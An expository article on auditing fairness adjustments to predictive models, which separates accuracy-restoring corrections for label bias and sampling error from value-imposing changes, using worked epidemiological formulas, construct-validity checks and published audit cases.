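# Telling accuracy-restoring corrections apart from value-imposing adjustments in model outputs

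## The two kinds of adjustment and how the same arithmetic can be either

Statistical and machine-learning models use recorded facts about people to produce an output, such as a risk score, a classification, or an estimate of something a doctor or judge cannot see directly. Developers often adjust these outputs. They may give some records more weight in training (reweighting), replace the recorded outcome with a different one, or rescale predictions that are too high or too low. They may also add or remove a group term, which makes the output depend directly on race, sex or another category, or impose a fairness constraint, which requires some rate, such as the rate of missed cases, to be equal across groups. Some of these changes correct an error in sampling or measurement, while others implement a view about what the model should predict or who should bear its mistakes. This distinction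 now figures in a US federal dispute over AI accuracy. The same operation can serve either purpose, so an auditor cannot tell which kind of adjustment it is from the operation alone.

Suppose a health system wants a model that estimates each adult patient's probability of having diabetes now. The target, which is what the user should learn from the output, is whether the patient has diabetes. The population is the system's adult patients. The developers train the model on health records, and the label, the outcome they train it to predict, is a recorded diagnosis. The diagnosis is also a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for the target. Blood tests provide a reference standard, a better measurement of the target for checking both the label and the output.

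A label can differ greatly from the target it stands for. *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023* covers 27,437 survey participants, of whom 3,467 had a diabetes diagnosis. Laboratory values (fasting glucose, or a marker of average blood sugar) pointed to diabetes in another 1,602 who had no diagnosis. Including these cases raises the share of the sample with diabetes from 12.6% to 18.5%. A model that predicted diagnoses perfectly would still miss nearly a third of the probable cases. It would also look well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks would match observed rates, if those rates were based on the same diagnoses.

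This kind of systematic error in a label is called label bias. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of arrest records. Among people who commit the same offence, particularly minor drug use, police arrest Black and white people at different rates, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that Black people will reoffend. The error is differential because its size depends on the group.

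An accuracy-restoring correction brings outputs closer to the true value of a stated target in a stated population, as adding the laboratory cases to the training labels would. A value-imposing adjustment rests on a view of what a model ought to predict, equalise or favour, and better measurement alone could not show that view to be mistaken. For example, the health system might invite one group for testing at a lower predicted risk because its managers think a missed case does more harm in that group. Evidence can bear on how much harm follows, but it can't settle how much weight that harm deserves. In a mixed adjustment, one part corrects measured error and the rest has to be justified on other grounds.

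The distinction concerns what would justify a change, not which kind is morally better. An insurer could use perfectly corrected disease risks to refuse cover to the sick. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) notes that American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and that a pretrial risk tool stopped counting missed court dates against defendants once enough time had passed. Deleting a bankruptcy removes a true record that may still help to predict default. The deletion expresses a view about how long a person should answer for the past, and lawmakers can adopt that view openly and for good reasons.

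### One gap, different histories

Take two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. Health records show a chronic disease in 200 members of A and 100 members of B, and a model trained on the records predicts average risks of 20% and 10%. A developer then doubles every predicted risk in B, so that both groups average 20%. It is impossible to tell from the arithmetic alone whether this is a correction.

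Suppose researchers re-examine everyone with a reliable test and find 200 cases in each group. Doctors had found all of A's cases but missed half of B's. The original outputs for B were therefore half the true risk, and doubling them makes them accurate.

Suppose instead that the re-examination finds no missed cases. Then B's rate is 10%, and the doubled outputs overstate it by 100 cases in every 1,000 people. The developer might still prefer the doubled outputs, perhaps because equal average scores would send similar numbers from each group to a specialist clinic. That reason concerns how appointments are shared out, and the doubling has made the outputs worse estimates of who is ill.

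Suppose the last result, 200 true cases in A and 100 in B, arose because local hospitals turned B's patients away for decades. Members of both groups fall ill equally often, but B's patients died sooner, so fewer members of B are alive with the disease today. If the hospitals had treated everyone alike, B's rate would have been 20%. Doubling B's predicted risk gives that rate, but it overstates the current risk, which the clinic needs to know to find its patients. Someone could still defend the doubled figure, for instance as the basis for a health budget that makes amends to B, and blood tests would not be evidence for or against that defence.

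Real adjustments often mix the two kinds. If re-examination finds 33 missed cases in B and none in A, B's true rate is 13.3%. Raising B's average from 10% to 13.3% corrects a measured error, but raising it further to 20% needs a different justification. A developer who cites the missed cases to defend the whole increase has justified only a third of it.

Whether doubling restores accuracy also depends on which cases the doctors missed. If they missed half of B's cases, doubling corrects the group's average risk, but it corrects each person's risk only if every true case in B was equally likely to be diagnosed. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which uses incomplete diagnoses to estimate how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, explicitly makes this assumption, calling it "random diagnosis within groups". If the doctors mostly overlooked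 B's younger patients, doubling everyone's estimate leaves younger patients' estimates too low and makes older patients' too high. If doctors catch exactly half the cases of every kind and never diagnose a healthy person, nobody's true probability of a recorded diagnosis can exceed 50%. A well-calibrated model that gives some members of B a 60% probability is therefore evidence against those assumptions, and doubling would give those people an impossible 120%.

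### From a recorded rate to a true rate

Epidemiologists have a standard formula for the repair. It needs two properties of the recording process. Sensitivity is the probability that the process flags a person who has the disease. Specificity is the probability that it clears a person who does not. The people whom the records list as ill are then a blend of true cases that the process caught and healthy people whom it flagged by mistake:

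recorded rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the estimator of Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The recorded rate for group B is 0.10. If doctors missed half the cases and never diagnosed a healthy person, sensitivity is 0.5 and specificity is 1, so the formula gives 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.20. If they made no mistakes, both are 1 and the result is 0.10 / 1 = 0.10. The table also includes the mixed case and one in which doctors made both kinds of mistake.

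| What re-examination of group B finds | Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate | Effect of doubling B's average to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors missed half the cases | 0.50 | 1.00 | 20% | Repairs the whole error |
| Doctors missed no cases | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10% | Overstates risk by 10 points |
| Doctors missed a quarter of the cases | 0.75 | 1.00 | 13.3% | Repairs 3.3 points, adds 6.7 without support |
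| Doctors missed half the cases and diagnosed 5% of healthy people | 0.50 | 0.95 | 11.1% | Repairs 1.1 points, adds 8.9 without support |

In the bottom row, doctors also missed half of B's cases, but that alone doesn't justify doubling. Of the 100 recorded cases, 44 are healthy people, and they nearly cancel out the 56 sick people the doctors overlooked. The correction requires evidence of how many recorded cases are false as well as how many real ones were missed.

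The error rates must also come from the right group. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula separately within each group, using that group's own sensitivity and specificity, unless there is reason to think the error is the same across groups. If doctors missed half the cases in A as well as in B, the true rates are 40% and 20%. Doubling B alone would then correct B's rate but leave A's at 20%, making the groups look equal when they are not.

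Edwards and colleagues give a real example of a downward correction. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, a rate of 5.3%. A separate study had compared the same test with a laboratory standard and found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Correcting with those values lowers the estimated rate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which the comparison study had measured on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. An accuracy-restoring correction can therefore still leave the true value poorly known.

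An auditor can use the formula's limits. The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to one, because the test then flags sick and healthy people equally often and its results give no information about the true rate. It can also return an impossible answer, below zero or above one. For example, if the recording process supposedly flags 15% of healthy people and a larger share of sick people, a recorded rate of 10% is impossible, so at least one of the error rates must be wrong for this population. When no validation data exist, Edwards and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which means recomputing the result under a range of plausible error rates after discarding impossible combinations.

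### What exists, what gets recorded, and what ought to exist

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), computer scientists who study fairness, make the same distinctions in more general terms in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They separate three "spaces". The construct space holds the qualities a decision-maker would like to base a decision on, the observed space holds the measurements that stand in for them, and the decision space holds the outcomes. For instance, a college may care about an applicant's perseverance but have only a questionnaire score. Nobody observes the construct space directly, so anyone who designs a fair procedure has to assume something about it.

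Friedler and colleagues describe two opposing assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements are faithful, so the difference between two applicants' scores is almost the same as the difference in their ability. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying quality, so a large gap in scores must come from the measurement. The right remedy depends on which assumption holds. If the measurements are faithful, treating people with similar scores similarly is fair, and forcing equal group outcomes is unfair. If the groups are equal and the measurements are skewed, forcing equal outcomes avoids discrimination, and trusting the scores produces it.

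For groups A and B, "what you see is what you get" corresponds to complete records and "we're all equal" to missed cases. Both assumptions can also be false, as with 33 missed cases, where the records exaggerate a gap that is partly real. Friedler and colleagues conclude that equalising outcomes in this situation discriminates against the group that truly ranks higher on the quality in question.

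Their framework, though, doesn't separate two cases that an auditor needs to tell apart. They allow a second reading of "we're all equal", on which the groups do differ but the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference arose from things outside people's control. Since this has "the same mathematical outcome" as real equality, they fold both readings into a single axiom. That is harmless for proving theorems, but when judging an adjustment, it groups a developer who has found missed cases with one who wants to make up for a lack of access to hospitals. Re-examination could prove the first developer wrong, but not the second.

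In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) distinguish the two by adding a "potential space", the capacities people have at birth. In their terms, life's bias makes groups diverge between potential and realised ability, and measurement bias makes them diverge between realised ability and the record. They borrow an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which a bank's files show that women repay loans less reliably than men. The same recorded gap could arise in two ways. Loan officers may let men pay late without recording it, so that the files are wrong and the women are equally reliable. Or more women may be raising children alone and find repayment harder, so that the files are accurate and the unfairness comes from the women's circumstances.

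Hertweck and colleagues also do not accept that a model should remove a difference between groups just because life caused it. Some differences might be just under some theories of justice. For example, they mention the view that parents who read to their children at bedtime do nobody an injustice, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and affects test scores. Deciding which differences call for redress requires a theory of justice, and such theories conflict. Measurement bias leaves far less room for this kind of dispute once everyone accepts the target.

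Mitchell and colleagues draw a similar distinction between biases in data. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is. It comes from unrepresentative samples or measurement error, as when credit files omit informal loans repaid within immigrant communities. Societal bias consists of objectionable social arrangements that accurate data record. In their example, perfectly measured crime data would have no statistical bias but would still be biased in the normative sense, because crime rates reflect social conditions and the choice of what to define as a crime. (Some critics go further and object that every target carries such values, but once a target has been stated, errors in measuring it are still errors.) A single variable can also contain both biases. Arrest counts, for example, mismeasure offending because policing is unequal.

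The same division applies to language models. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) separates descriptive questions, about the world as it is, from normative ones, about how it should be. For example, which of two countries had the larger share of Christians in 2010 is a descriptive question, while whether there should be a greater effort to bring some group into an occupation is a normative one. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks the paper examines, more than half don't make clear which kind they test. A typical one compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", without specifying whether the completions should match actual employment or an equal world. A developer who adjusts a model to do well on such a test can't tell whether the adjustment made the model more or less accurate, because the test doesn't define accuracy.

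### Why the records alone cannot settle it

Even a careful analysis of the training data cannot show which history produced a gap. With a specificity of 1, the recorded rate is sensitivity times true rate, so a sensitivity of 0.5 and a true rate of 0.20 give the same recorded rate as a sensitivity of 1 and a true rate of 0.10. If doctors miss cases at random within group B, the same ambiguity exists in every subgroup of B, however finely an analyst divides it. Collecting more records of the same kind only makes the estimate of the recorded rate more precise.

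The usual check on a model is to test its calibration against recorded diagnoses. The undoubled model agrees with the records and the doubled one does not, whichever history is true, so an auditor who uses this check will reject the doubling even when it is right.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports experiments that Baumann and four colleagues ran on artificial data with known biases inserted. In a college-admissions scenario, applicants from one group had lower test scores. In some runs past disadvantage had lowered their actual skills, and in others their skills were equal but the test understated them. The two biases produced very similar patterns in the observable data but called for different treatment. When skills really differed, hiding group membership from the model changed nothing, because the scores already carried the information. When the test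 understated skills, a model that could see group membership compensated for the error, and hiding group membership reduced accuracy and introduced unfairness. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which builds on the same data generator, observes that the two biases are mathematically equivalent for the label in that generator, and that they have separate parameters only to mark their different sources.

Baumann and colleagues also simulated a bank whose repayment records favoured men, although men and women were equally creditworthy. Most of the fairness corrections they applied to those records failed to make the outcomes fair when judged by true creditworthiness. Anyone who saw only the records would have judged the model fair and accurate.

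*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) measures the same failure in image analysis. The researchers corrupted one group's labels on purpose, so they knew both the true performance gap between groups and the gap an auditor would see. On a collection of face photographs, raising the corruption from 50% to 75% shrank the visible gap from 11.4% to 10.0% but widened the true gap from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer trying to close the visible gap could have made the true one larger.

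What can tell the histories apart has to come from outside the outputs and the training data:

- Re-examining a random sample of both groups with a reference standard separates missed cases from a real difference. The sample has to include people without a recorded diagnosis, since that is where the missed cases are. As *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) puts it, such people are "unlabeled" rather than known to be healthy.
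- A validation study of the recording process can supply sensitivity and specificity for each group. A study from elsewhere helps only if the process makes the same errors in the population at hand.
- Evidence about who entered the data can expose a sampling error. Mitchell and colleagues point out that pretrial models usually learn from defendants whom judges released, because nobody can observe what the detained would have done.
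- Historical and causal evidence, such as admission registers from the hospitals that refused B's patients, can show how a real difference arose. It cannot by itself show that a model should erase the difference.

Where none of this exists, assumptions have to supply the information that the records lack. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, for example, assumes that people with the same recorded symptoms are equally likely to have the condition whichever group they belong to. A sensitivity analysis at least makes such assumptions explicit. If the records contain no false diagnoses and doctors caught between half and all of B's cases, B's true rate lies between 10% and 20%, and the developer who doubles has picked the top of that range.

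## First step: state what the output is supposed to measure

Whether doubling group B's risk scores is a correction depends on what people use the scores for, so an auditor has to establish what the output is supposed to measure before judging any change to it. Developers rarely write this down in one place, so the auditor usually infers it from the product's marketing, the buyer's intended use, the training label and the decision based on the output.

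Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) describe such a search in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations. The auditor asks a health system's staff which variable their "risk engine" predicts, and the team leader answers "risk". According to the developer's promotional material, the model predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year. The auditor then asks how the staff use the scores and learns that they use them to identify patients whose health is likely to get worse and enrol them in a programme of extra help. The label is cost, which serves as a proxy for the target, need for care.

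The decision matters most in this search, because the same label can suit one decision and not another. Software that predicts missed clinic appointments is an example. Obermeyer and colleagues give the ideal target as appointments that patients miss voluntarily, and they warn that a model trained on all missed appointments will penalise people who face barriers to access. But a clinic that uses the prediction to double-book slots needs to know whether the patient will turn up, whatever the reason. The reason does matter if the clinic uses the prediction to drop unreliable patients from its list. If the developer lowers the predicted risk for patients without a car, since they often miss appointments through no fault of their own, the output could get closer to the target for the second decision, but it gets worse for the first.

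When the marketing, label and decision imply different targets, the auditor should take the target from the decision, because that is where errors do harm. The label still determines what the output estimates, and the marketing shapes what users believe about it. The developer can fix the mismatch by training on a better label, telling users what the output estimates, or no longer offering the output for that decision. If one score is used for two decisions, it may need two targets, and the auditor may have to give two verdicts on the same adjustment.

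A target also has to be specific enough to measure. Most US emergency departments rank arriving patients with an index that combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a guess at how many resources the patient will use. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a hospital that wanted to know whether this index missed urgent cases more often in some groups. They asked emergency physicians and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. A team then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records, so that an auditor could count urgent cases.

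Tal (2023), a philosopher of measurement, poses three questions in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*: what the labels in the data reflect, what the developers intended them to reflect, and how the intended label differs from the target as the people using the output define it. If a clinic's files list cancelled appointments as missed, the labels don't reflect what the developers intended, and correcting the files will fix the problem. Even with accurate files, the intended label can still differ from the users' target, which Tal calls target specification bias.

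### Checking whether the measure fits the concept

Many targets, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, cannot be observed directly. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct. Construct validity is how well a set of measurements captures the construct and supports the uses people make of those measurements. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea to algorithms and breaks it into seven checks. Several of its examples come from value-added models, which many US school districts use to estimate teachers' effectiveness from changes in their pupils' test scores.

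| Check | What the auditor asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | One experienced teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else? | Test scores capture only part of what makes a teacher effective |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other, well-validated measures of the construct? | One teacher scored low despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
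| Discriminant validity | Do the scores track some other construct more than they should? | A measure of social status that correlated perfectly with gender would be suspect |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related facts that the developers did not build in? | Measured height should help to predict weight |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | Income, used as a measure of social status, fits the known link between status and health, except among groups such as wealthy students |
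| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? | Teachers began to "teach to the test" |

Jacobs and Wallach add a separate check for reliability: similar inputs should give similar outputs at different times. The jump from 6 to 96 fails this check too, since a teacher's effectiveness is unlikely to change that much in a year. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine language models that act as judges.

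Validity comes in degrees, and some of the checks can falsely reassure an auditor. COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with other tools that rely on arrests, but only because they all share the same weakness. Convergence is good evidence only when the comparison measure has passed the other checks.

The last check in the table also differs from the rest because measurement can't settle it. To judge consequences, Jacobs and Wallach ask what world we wish to live in. If good consequences count towards validity, a developer could describe any welcome change as a more valid measurement. An auditor who wants to know whether a change restores accuracy should record its consequences separately.

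Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disagreements about how to measure a construct from disagreements about what it means. When people agree on the meaning, evidence can often settle how to measure it. Disagreements about the meaning are about values, even if people express them in mathematical language.

### How developers choose a target in practice

The textbook order is to define the construct, design a measure and then collect data. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found a different order when they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, for *Measurement as Bricolage*. In hour-long sessions in late 2023, each participant first described how the target variable in a past project was chosen. Each then chose among several possible outcomes for a hypothetical task, such as predicting which students were "academically at risk". The interviewers next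 showed them how well a model could predict each outcome and asked them to reconsider their choice.

The participants mostly started from whatever data they had and adjusted the target until it worked. They weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, cost, and how easily the definition would carry over to other places, and they often compromised on validity. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Validity was easier to compromise on because there is no comparable number for it.

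One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with a cardiovascular outcome. It was hard to predict, so the participant switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already in the model. Performance improved partly because the inputs overlapped with the definition of the outcome. The project aimed to demonstrate a method, and the participant said the overlap would matter more in a clinic.

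Another participant dropped a project. The team wanted to flag people at risk of coeliac disease among all patients in a general clinic, but only those who already looked ill to a doctor had test results. The model predicted those results well, but its training data came from the wrong population, and redefining the target could not fix that.

Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and relied largely on what people remembered, so the interviews don't show how common such label changes are. But they do give an auditor reason to ask which labels a team tried and abandoned, and why, since changing the label can improve every performance figure while moving the output further from its target.

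*Open Veins of AI Auditing*, by Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) of the auditing organisation Eticas, describes an audit of a national child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country. The system scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven administrative sources. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices, with alerts for children in the top 5% of estimated risk. Officials present the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model actually predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family. That label was chosen over four others because the model could predict it best. Many children whose rights are seriously violated never enter such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise, or the agency never hears of them.

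Separation is rare, at roughly 3 children in every 1,000. The system's headline figure was an AUC of 0.94, but at the alert threshold it detected only 73% of the children who were separated. Among 10,000 children, about 30 would be separated. If the system flags the top 5%, it raises 500 alerts, which include about 22 of those 30 children and 478 others. Strictly, AUC does not depend on how common separation is, though Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that its rarity inflates the figure. But AUC does not show how the system performs at the alert threshold, where nearly all the alerts are for children who will not be separated.

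These figures measure only how well the model predicts separation. Some of the 478 other children may be suffering abuse that the agency never discovered and that the label therefore doesn't record. Raising the detection rate from 73% to 95% would make the model better at predicting separation, but it might not help caseworkers find any more children in danger. Eticas recommended telling every user what the score estimates. It delivered its report in March 2020, but the bodies that commissioned the audit never released it, so the public evidence is the auditors' own account.

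### Why no target is neutral

Somebody chose the target being recovered, and they could have chosen a different one. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this and write that the ideal target "embodies our value system". The philosopher Stinson (2022) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that bias can also enter when people select a problem, before anyone collects data. Her example is a project that tried to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. The objection to attempting this would remain even with better photographs.

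*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) turns this objection into a form of review. Representational veracity is the extent to which stored data still represent people and phenomena accurately and responsibly when the data are used, rather than when they were collected. Reviewers examine whether they can trace the data's history, whether the labels and categories still fit, whether the original permission covers the new use, and whether the communities affected can contest it. Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures its construct. Adebamowo and colleagues also want reviewers to decide whether the construct is an ethically appropriate target.

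Adebamowo and colleagues supply ten prompts for reviewers, including whether the proxy tracks the construct in every population where the model will be used and whether a negative label might mean only that nobody tested the patient. The last is whether the paper's strongest claim exceeds what the weakest part of its data can support. Reviewers apply all ten to studies that make claims about subgroups, equity, public health, clinical use or transfer to new settings, and only the last to lower-stakes work. If a representation falls short, the reviewer may narrow the claim, ask for documentation or, in the worst cases, reject the study. Adebamowo and colleagues derived the scheme by argument and illustrated it with published cases, but they did not test whether it helps reviewers reach better decisions.

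Adebamowo and colleagues' main example is a case in which health cost was used as a proxy for need. They maintain that cost would have passed a conventional validity test, but Jacobs and Wallach apply their checks to the same proxy and find that it fails several. The disagreement disappears once we state what the proxy is supposed to measure. Cost is a reasonable measure of how much care people use but a poor measure of how much they need. Adebamowo and colleagues are right that validity checks cannot establish that need is what matters, but the checks can expose the mismatch once someone has decided that it is.

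A second objection concerns how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to decisions scientists make during the research itself, such as how to classify a borderline tissue sample. Philosophers call the chance of error in such judgements inductive risk.

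Developers reason this way without using the term. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed accepted an imperfect proxy because the application was not "high stakes", but would have been stricter about a model for university admissions.

Inductive risk can also be built into the output. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital tool that warns staff when a patient may deteriorate. It is trained to predict death in hospital. In the audited records, it predicted that 31.2% of men would die and 17.4% did; for women, the figures were 26.2% and 12.3%. The over-prediction is deliberate because it reduces missed deaths, though it also causes more false alarms. Scaling the output down would restore accuracy if staff read it as an estimate of how many patients will die. But if they read it as an alarm, the change would overrule a judgement that a missed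 death is worse than an unnecessary check.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others act on them. A developer does much the same by publishing a calibrated risk and letting each hospital set its own threshold. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability must first accept that it is correct. Anyone who reports the corrected HIV rate from the previous section, for example, has to trust the small validation study behind it. Publishing the large standard error beside the estimate doesn't remove that judgement, but it lets readers who face different stakes judge the estimate for themselves.

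### Accuracy relative to a declared target

These objections show that a correction is never neutral in every respect, but not that accuracy is a matter of opinion. Tal's work on measurement standards illustrates the difference. Scientists define the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from an undisturbed caesium atom. People chose that definition, and no real clock meets it perfectly, but physicists can still estimate how far each clock departs from it. Likewise, a health system's decision to search for diabetes before some other disease reflects its priorities, but once it has decided, a missed case of diabetes is an error regardless of anyone's priorities.

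The reply works well for diabetes because doctors largely agree on what diabetes is, but "need" is harder to define. Suppose one patient has six advanced chronic conditions that a care programme would barely improve, and another has two poorly controlled conditions that the programme could bring under control. The first patient has the greater need if need means burden of illness, and the second if it means capacity to benefit. Moving the second patient up the list is therefore a correction only if need means capacity to benefit, and otherwise it distorts the ranking. Better blood tests would improve the ranking under either definition, but someone would still have to choose which definition to use.

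Merit raises the same difficulty. When the UK cancelled its university entry exams in 2020 because of COVID-19, an algorithm assigned the grades. Stinson recounts that it tended to lower the grades teachers had given students at state schools, while private school students were more likely to have theirs raised. Whether restoring the teachers' grades would have been a correction depends on what the grades were supposed to measure. If they were supposed to measure how a student would have done in the exam, auditors could compare teachers' past predictions with past results. If they were supposed to measure what the student had learned, the exam would itself be a proxy. If they were supposed to measure the student's promise given the quality of the school, someone would have to decide how much allowance to make for a bad school, a decision that evidence about schools could inform but not settle.

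Tal argues that when decision-makers write a fairness criterion into the target, meeting the criterion becomes part of being accurate. This is coherent, but it would let a developer turn almost any preference into a measurement. The developer who doubled group B's scores could declare the target to be "the risk B would face if hospitals had treated everyone alike", and the doubling would become accurate by definition. Tal recommends consulting widely when patients, doctors, insurers and others disagree about the target. That helps, but an auditor also needs a rule for classifying the change.

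A workable rule is to judge an adjustment against the target users relied on before anyone proposed the adjustment. If the decision the output informs and the product's claims show that users wanted to know who is ill, switching to a label that better records illness restores accuracy. If the developer changes the target, that change needs a reason other than accuracy, however carefully the developer measures the new quantity. The new target may well be better, but users should still learn that the number now means something different.

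### What the auditor writes down

The auditor should finish this step with a short written record, before looking at how the adjustment changes any results. For the clinic that double-books appointments, it might look like this:

| Entry | Record for a missed-appointment score |
|---|---|
| Target | Probability that the patient misses the appointment for any reason |
| Population | All adults with a booking, including new patients with no attendance history |
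| Time horizon | The next booked appointment |
| Condition of treatment | The usual text reminder, with no phone call from staff |
| Who chose these | The operations manager, after asking reception staff; nobody asked patients |

The population entry should cover everyone who receives a score. The developers of the child-welfare model excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children with no parental information from training and testing, yet the system scores them every month. The time horizon matters because "high risk" has no definite meaning without a time period. One participant in the study by Guerdan and colleagues chose among a single lesson, a week, a semester and a year by considering how soon a change to the teaching software could plausibly affect learning.

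The condition of treatment is the easiest entry to overlook. If staff used to phone the patients they expected to miss appointments, those patients' records will understate how often they would miss appointments without a call. Tal describes a pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk because hospitals had treated them intensively. The last entry should give the names and the reason for the choice. For the child-welfare model, caseworkers would have learned from it that the label was chosen because it was the easiest outcome to predict.

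## Checking reweighting: which population do the weights describe?

Reweighted records describe a population, which may differ from the one the auditor recorded alongside the target. Weights that bring a lopsided sample closer to the recorded population correct a sampling error. If the weights describe a population that doesn't exist anywhere, the developer needs some other reason for using them.

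### Weights that undo uneven sampling

Suppose a population is split evenly between groups A and B, and 10% of A and 30% of B have a disease, so the overall rate is 20%. A research team recruits 800 people from A and 200 from B. It finds 80 cases in A and 60 in B, so the raw average is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. The team has measured the rate in each group correctly, but its overall rate is too low because A is overrepresented in the sample.

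Post-stratification repairs this by giving each person a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

The weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for members of A and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for members of B. A's 80 cases now count as 50 and B's 60 cases as 150. The sample still counts as 1,000 people, so the weighted rate is 200 / 1,000 = 20%.

Inverse-probability weighting weights each person by one divided by their chance of entering the sample. If each group has 10,000 members, the team recruited 8% of A and 2% of B, so the weights are 12.5 and 50. Members of B again count four times as much as members of A, so the result is the same. This version is more flexible because a statistician can estimate the chance of inclusion from many characteristics at once.

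Both methods assume that, within each group, the people in the sample resemble the people outside it. Suppose instead that ill members of B were twice as likely to volunteer as healthy ones. The 30% rate that the team found in B would then correspond to a true rate of 17.6%, and the rate in the whole population would be 13.8%. The weighted estimate of 20% would be much further from the truth than the raw 14%, because giving B more weight magnifies the error in its data.

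The population shares also have to be right, and everyone in the population must have had some chance of inclusion, since weighting can't add people who are missing from the data. Sampling weights also can't correct wrong labels. If doctors missed half of B's cases, the weights give the wrong rate for B more influence. Even when all the assumptions hold, weighting reduces precision. Half of the estimate now depends on 200 people, and by a standard approximation the weighted sample is about as precise as a sample of 640 evenly weighted people.

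The effect of the weights on a predictive model depends on whether its inputs distinguish the groups. If group membership is an input, the model can learn the rates of 10% and 30% from the raw sample. If no input helps separate the groups, the model would predict 14% for everyone, and the weights would raise that to 20%.

### Weights that make the groups equal

The computer scientists Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out a method that they call reweighing. It uses a different formula:

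weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. The table applies both sets of weights to the sample of 1,000.

| People in the sample | Number | Post-stratification weight | Weighted number | Reweighing weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
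| A, ill | 80 | 0.625 | 50 | 1.400 | 112 |
| A, healthy | 720 | 0.625 | 450 | 0.956 | 688 |
| B, ill | 60 | 2.5 | 150 | 0.467 | 28 |
| B, healthy | 140 | 2.5 | 350 | 1.229 | 172 |

After reweighing, both groups have an illness rate of 14% (112 of 800 in A and 28 of 200 in B), and A still makes up four-fifths of the total. The real population has different rates and different shares. A model trained with these weights underestimates B's illness rate by more than half.

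Weights that depend on the label are a warning sign. Post-stratification by group gives ill and healthy members of B the same weight, whereas reweighing counts a healthy member more than twice as much as an ill one. This doesn't prove that the adjustment is value-imposing, because sampling can depend on the label too. A team that recruited every ill person but only one healthy person in ten would have to give the healthy people ten times the weight. An auditor should therefore ask what recruitment process would justify the weights.

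Reweighing can still be a correction if the difference between the groups comes from how people recorded the label. Kamiran and Calders imagine a survey in which interviewers answer vague questions about hospital patients, such as whether the patient is anxious, and the interviewer in Eindhoven says yes more readily than the others. If patients everywhere are equally anxious, equalising the rates removes a measurement error. But Kamiran and Calders recommend the same approach for a bank that could predict default more accurately by using ethnicity as a proxy for whether a customer's family would help with repayments. Here the difference in risk is real, and they would give up the accuracy because this use of ethnicity is unlawful and, in their view, unethical.

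Even when the true rates are equal, reweighing may give both groups the wrong rate. If A's recorded rate of 10% is right and doctors diagnosed too many people in B, the true rate is 10% in both groups. If B's recorded rate of 30% is right and doctors missed two-thirds of A's cases, the true rate is 30% in both. Reweighing produces 14% in either case because it averages the two recorded rates, weighted by each group's size in the sample.

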